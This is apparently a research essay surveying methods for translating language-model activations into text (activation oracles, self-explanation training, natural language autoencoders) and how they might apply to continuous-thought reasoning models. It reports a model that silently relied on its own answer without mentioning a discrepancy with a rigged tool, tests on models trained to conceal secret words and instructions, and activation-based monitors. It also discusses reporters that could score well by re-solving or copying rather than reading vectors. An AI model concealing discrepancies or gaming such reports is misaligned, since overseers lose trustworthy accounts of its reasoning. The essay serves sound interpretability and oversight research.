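1. Run the target model (the model under study) on some text, such as a film review, and save its hidden states from one layer at one or more positions.
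2. Write a prompt for a second model, the oracle. The prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each saved vector, and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The review itself isn't in the prompt.
3. Run the oracle. After its second layer, add each saved vector to the hidden state at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle answer in words.

The addition in step 3 is

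h_i′ = h_i + |h_i| · v_i / |v_i|

where h_i is the oracle's own hidden state at placeholder i, v_i is the saved vector, and the bars mean length. Every inserted vector ends up as long as the hidden state it joins, so the oracle can handle vectors from different layers. The cost is that the original length of v_i is lost.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds. In the first, the target model is told to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behaviour. In the second, the oracle answers yes or no to questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the third, it receives vectors from a stretch of 1 to 20 tokens of ordinary text and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came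 just before or after. The third kind needs no human labels because the text itself contains the answers. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one GPU.

The researchers then tested the oracles on target models that had undergone extra training to hold information that never appears in the prompt. Some had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Others had learned invented facts about fictional people. For these models, the oracle received only the activations from a sentence containing a fictional person's name.

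| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word, Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 4%, best interpretability tool |
| A hidden instruction, Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52%, best interpretability tool |
| Facts about fictional people, open-weight models | about 14% | about 5%, oracle without training |
| The same, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | |
| The subject of a model's extra training | 2 points out of 5 | 2 points out of 5, a specialized tool |

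In the last test, the oracle received a kind of input that was not in its training data: the differences between two models' activations. Training on all three kinds of example gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test. Adding the text-prediction task improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

These percentages are low for a tool that people would want to rely on. An oracle that names the right secret word 21% of the time is usually wrong, and its answers don't show which ones are right. Karvonen and colleagues list this as an important limitation. Their training never rewarded an oracle for expressing uncertainty, so it usually answers even when its confidence is low. Some of the failures may come from the vectors. The models that had learned the invented facts answered over 80% of open questions about them correctly, but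 did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not hold the facts in a stable form.

### The same prompt with continuous thoughts

An ordinary model never receives its own hidden states as input, so an oracle built from one has to learn to read them. Coconut and CODI models already receive their hidden states as input, and their usual input mixes words and vectors, as an oracle prompt does. A researcher could save the six vectors from the team problem, put them in a new prompt between the usual start and end markers, follow them with the question "What was the first intermediate result?", and train the model to answer 8. With CODI, the researcher should save the vectors after they pass through the two-layer network, because the model receives them in that form.

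Nobody seems to have published a general oracle for continuous thoughts. Two narrower projects, syvb's Cocoracle and the method of Zhao and colleagues, come closest.

One obstacle is that the oracle must be able to answer questions. The models that Karvonen and colleagues used had all learned to follow instructions, and the smallest has eight billion parameters, whereas GPT-2 had not learned to follow instructions. The Coconut and CODI versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* would be a better starting point, as long as latent training hasn't eroded their ability to answer, as chess training did in two other models.

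The text-prediction task is also a poor fit for continuous thoughts. The text before a continuous thought is the question, so the oracle would learn to recover the 3, the 5 and the 2 of the team problem from the vectors. It could then solve the problem itself and answer "8, then 16" without reading either result. Researchers who study ordinary activations call this kind of recovery "text inversion", and they devised the test with fictional people to rule it out. With continuous thoughts, text inversion could let the oracle re-derive the answer even when the question is hidden. The risk is greatest for Coconut on GPT-2, whose vectors often contain the starting numbers.

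### Whether a model explains itself better than another model

An oracle built from a copy of the target isn't strictly the model reporting on itself, because training changes the copy but not the target. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* and ask whether such a copy explains the target better than other models with the same training.

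Their target was Llama-3.1-8B. They took directions in its hidden states from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into a large set of recurring features. Existing software had already attached a short description to each feature, such as "city names" for one that responds to Tokyo and Paris. The explainer receives the direction as a vector in place of a word and learns to write the description:

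L_feature = −log P(description | v, layer)

An explainer whose vectors have a different number of entries also needs a linear map to translate v into its own format.

Li and colleagues scored the explainers in two ways, both out of 100. For features kept out of training, a language model rated how well the explainer's description matched the existing one. Complete hidden states have no existing description, so another model used the explainer's text to predict where the vector would be active, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

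| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Complete hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
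| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable than the target but explains it worse. The table suggests that the target's advantage comes from a shared vector format, which is a more modest explanation than "privileged access", as Li and colleagues call it. The target's close relatives explain it about as well as it explains itself, and fitting the map in advance nearly tripled the large model's score on complete hidden states. Wei and colleagues suspected the same cause when SIM-CoT's small decoder, which starts from the same model, beat larger ones.

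This condition is also weaker than the one Singh and colleagues set, because a model could read its own vectors better than other models read them and still write a report that someone could have guessed from the question.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. In one, the explainer predicts how the target's output changes when researchers replace a hidden state, for example by swapping one from "Paris is the capital of" for one from "Rome is the capital of". In the other, it predicts how the answer changes when part of the input is missing.

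Later evidence on self-knowledge is divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first model's behaviour. In every model family, the model's own explanation helped more than one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This control would also suit latent reasoning, because both explainers see the same question and defend the same answer. The advantage could partly come from the model's written reasoning, but Gemma 3, the only family without any, showed it as well. It could also come from the model's general knowledge of its own habits rather than memory of that particular run. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better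 than they judged other models'.

These results suggest that the reporter for a CODI model should be trained from a copy of that model or a close relative. A stronger model from another family would first have to learn the vector format.

### Text from which the vector can be rebuilt

All the methods so far need someone to supply correct answers. Anthropic has a method that doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to rebuild h. Both try to reduce

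L = average of |h − R(description)|²

where R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, because the error can't flow back through discrete words. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / average |h − h̄|², where h̄ is the average activation. A description that is no better than the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

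This loss does not keep the descriptions readable, and in early runs some became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. This brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model's language, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the score fell only a little.

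In a case resembling latent arithmetic, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum whose answer is 491, using a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbal descriptions suggested that it had silently worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that stored answer. A separate technique that traces influence between features supported this account.

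The descriptions also have some causal connection to behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse references, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed about half the time. Replacing the hidden state outright with a rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

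The descriptions get themes right more often than specifics. They contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Such errors matter little to someone who only wants to know the general topic of a model's thoughts. They would make the descriptions useless for the team problem, where 16 is right and 18 is wrong but both fit the theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs at neighbouring positions, but that check would help less with six vectors that each hold a different value.

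A description can have this problem and still get a high reconstruction score. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the variance in a model's continuous thoughts comes from their position in the latent phase, 25% from the intermediate value, and 15% from other factors, all independent. A description that gives only the position scores 0.60. Adding the right value raises the score to 0.85, and adding a wrong value lowers it to 0.35 if the reconstructor relies on it, because the squared difference between two unrelated values averages twice their variance. So "third vector in an arithmetic problem" would score fairly well while omitting the 8.

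The method also takes a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens per activation, or about 3,000 for six continuous thoughts, whereas GPT-2 needs about 25 tokens to write out its reasoning directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer a verbalizer's descriptions to a model's answers about its earlier state, because the model can draw new inferences from the whole context when it answers, while the verbalizer sees only a single activation. They also turned some verbalizers into question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings moved the scores by about ten points in either direction. When asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A question gives the oracle a cue for a plausible guess, so an "8" that appears unprompted in a description is better evidence that the vector held an 8 than a yes to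 "Did this vector hold an 8?"

By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate activations into text to build monitors for its models. Lindsey (2026) judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic uses them anyway partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a reader to check.

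### Four possible training targets

Suppose a researcher wants a Coconut or CODI model to report accurately on its vectors and can choose what to reward. The model receives its six vectors and a request to describe them, perhaps with the original question hidden.

**Gold steps.** The obvious choice is the dataset's own solution:

L_gold = −log P(gold steps | z_1, …, z_6, request)

The labels are easy to get in large numbers, but they describe the problem rather than the model. For example, Coconut on GPT-2 probably added 36, 40 and 46 in one step. This loss would penalize a report that gave the single sum and reward one that included the 76 from the gold trace. A reporter that sees the question can score almost perfectly by solving the problem in writing. Even if the question is hidden, the reporter may recover the numbers from the vectors and solve the problem from those. Letting the reporter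 give weighted alternatives doesn't help, because the target is one solution, and even a dataset with several solutions wouldn't record how much weight the model gave each.

**Steps verified by editing the question.** The forward chaining procedure of Dilgren and Wiegreffe can supply labels that depend on the model:

L_verified = −log P(verified steps | z_1, …, z_6, request)

These labels would give the single sum in the example above, as long as the procedure verified it.

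The procedure verifies far more traces for correct answers than for wrong ones, so a reporter trained on them would see mostly correct, legible reasoning, where the model's steps usually match a textbook's. Training would therefore do little to penalize a reporter that solves each problem again instead of reading the vectors. Giving extra weight to problems on which the verified steps differ from the gold trace would increase the penalty. Because the procedure relies on the logit lens, the reporter could also learn to leave out any value that the lens misses.

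The procedure currently uses only the top-ranked number at each position. A researcher could include the second and third, but the weights would have to come from the output layer, which exaggerates the lead of the strongest candidate.

**Text from which the vector can be rebuilt.** Applied to a continuous thought, Anthropic's loss becomes

L_rebuild = average of |z − R(report)|²

and needs no labels. It is the only one of these objectives that directly rewards listing alternatives. Take the earlier mixture of three steps, with weights of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and embeddings at right angles. The squared length of the vector is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the reward depends on how much of it the report accounts for:

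| Report | Share of squared length explained |
|---|---|
| A 0.5 | 66% |
| A 0.5, B 0.3 | 89% |
| A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2 | 100% |

The reward for mentioning a candidate grows with the square of its weight, so mentioning C, which has a fifth of the weight, earns only 11% of the reward. A reporter that has to be brief would omit C first.

A reporter could also cheat by copying the question. Without random sampling, a trained model always produces the same vectors for a given question. If the report contains the whole question, a reconstructor that started as a copy of the model could in principle rerun the latent phase and recover z exactly, even though the report describes none of the reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid full copying because their activations come from contexts longer than the 500-token limit on descriptions. School problems are much shorter, so the limit for continuous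 thoughts would have to be perhaps a dozen tokens, enough for "8 = 3 + 5" but not for the problem's story.

**Predictions under an intervention.** The last target leaves the contents aside and asks what the vectors do:

L_intervention = −log P(outcome | z_1, …, z_6, change)

A model could be trained to predict its answer after a change to its vectors, such as "replace the fifth vector with the average for 20". The label is the answer the model gives when a researcher makes that change. This applies Li and colleagues' patching task to continuous thoughts. The labels come from the model's own runs, so they include its failures. The CODI model on Llama often didn't answer 28 after that swap, so a reporter that always added 8 and 20 would often be wrong. Training on these labels could also teach a model to report that its vectors made no difference.

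A reporter can again score well without using the vectors, by learning only how often outcomes change. Chang and colleagues measured a rate of 10.7%, and a reporter that always gives that probability has an average loss of 0.49 bits, compared with 1 bit for always answering 50%. Equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases would remove that advantage. Li and colleagues also had too few changed outputs, so they replaced hidden states across a block of layers at once to get more.

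Interventions can test only indirectly whether a reporter detects the alternatives in a mixture. Suppose a vector mixes A, B and C, with B and C weighted 3 to 2. If the model's next step follows those weights, erasing A should leave B with a 60% chance and C with 40%. A reporter that detects only A can't predict this. But a reporter could predict such numbers well and still be unable to put the vector's contents into a sentence.

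When the labels are gold or verified steps, swapping vectors during training would penalize a reporter that re-derives the steps from the visible question. In half of the examples, the researcher would insert the vectors from another problem and use that problem's steps as the label. A reporter that solves the visible question would then be right at most about half the time, while one that reads the vectors could be right every time. Swapping would no longer be an independent test once it was used in training, so the researcher should reserve another kind of check for testing, such as adding a candidate to a vector.

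A model could also learn to report weights by training on mixtures whose weights are already known. In Soft Thinking, for example, the model computes the weights before it builds each mixture. Researchers could instead choose the weights themselves. It is unknown whether this training would carry over to Coconut's vectors, and a pretrained model might first have to learn to notice more than the word with the largest weight.

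### Vectors learned without written steps

The four targets would fare differently if the model had learned its vectors by reinforcement learning, with no written steps to copy. Researchers have begun working on such training, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Butt and colleagues on using reinforcement learning to train soft tokens, which are mixtures of embeddings.

Gold steps would lose most of their value. A dataset might still contain them, but training would not have pushed the vectors towards them, and a reporter that learned to recite them would only be solving the problem in words. Verified steps would be available only if the output layer could still decode the model's numbers. Better lenses might help. Wang and colleagues describe fitting the Jacobian lens with ordinary text and no worked solutions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe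 a version that treats clusters of hidden states separately and more reliably reveals the intermediate values in a model's reasoning. It is meant for ordinary activations, though, and the original lens recovered little from the chess model's continuous thoughts.

Training a model to describe a vector well enough to rebuild it requires no written steps, but the training has to start from readable descriptions. Anthropic's verbalizer was first trained on summaries of the text before each activation, and training was unstable without them. The text before a continuous thought is the question, so a summary of it would describe the problem and encourage the copying described above. Summaries of written solutions would put textbook steps back into the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be in a form the model can't express in language, although they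 haven't seen this limit their audits.

Training a model to predict the effects of interventions would depend least on knowing how its vectors encode information. A researcher can erase or swap a vector without decoding it, then use the model's next answer as the training label. A model trained this way might report "without the fourth vector, the answer would be 12 instead of 24", which researchers could check and use even if nobody could say what the fourth vector represents. Such a report would describe the effects of the reasoning but not its content.

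Content is more likely to be readable if the reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. The model's hidden states got their format from training to predict words, and some of that format should persist for a while. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles could read models that had been trained further, even though the oracles weren't retrained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their verbalizers carry over between versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. An oracle trained before the reinforcement learning might therefore keep working during its early stages. Researchers could run the swap test at regular intervals to find out when the oracle stops working, then retrain it on the new vectors.
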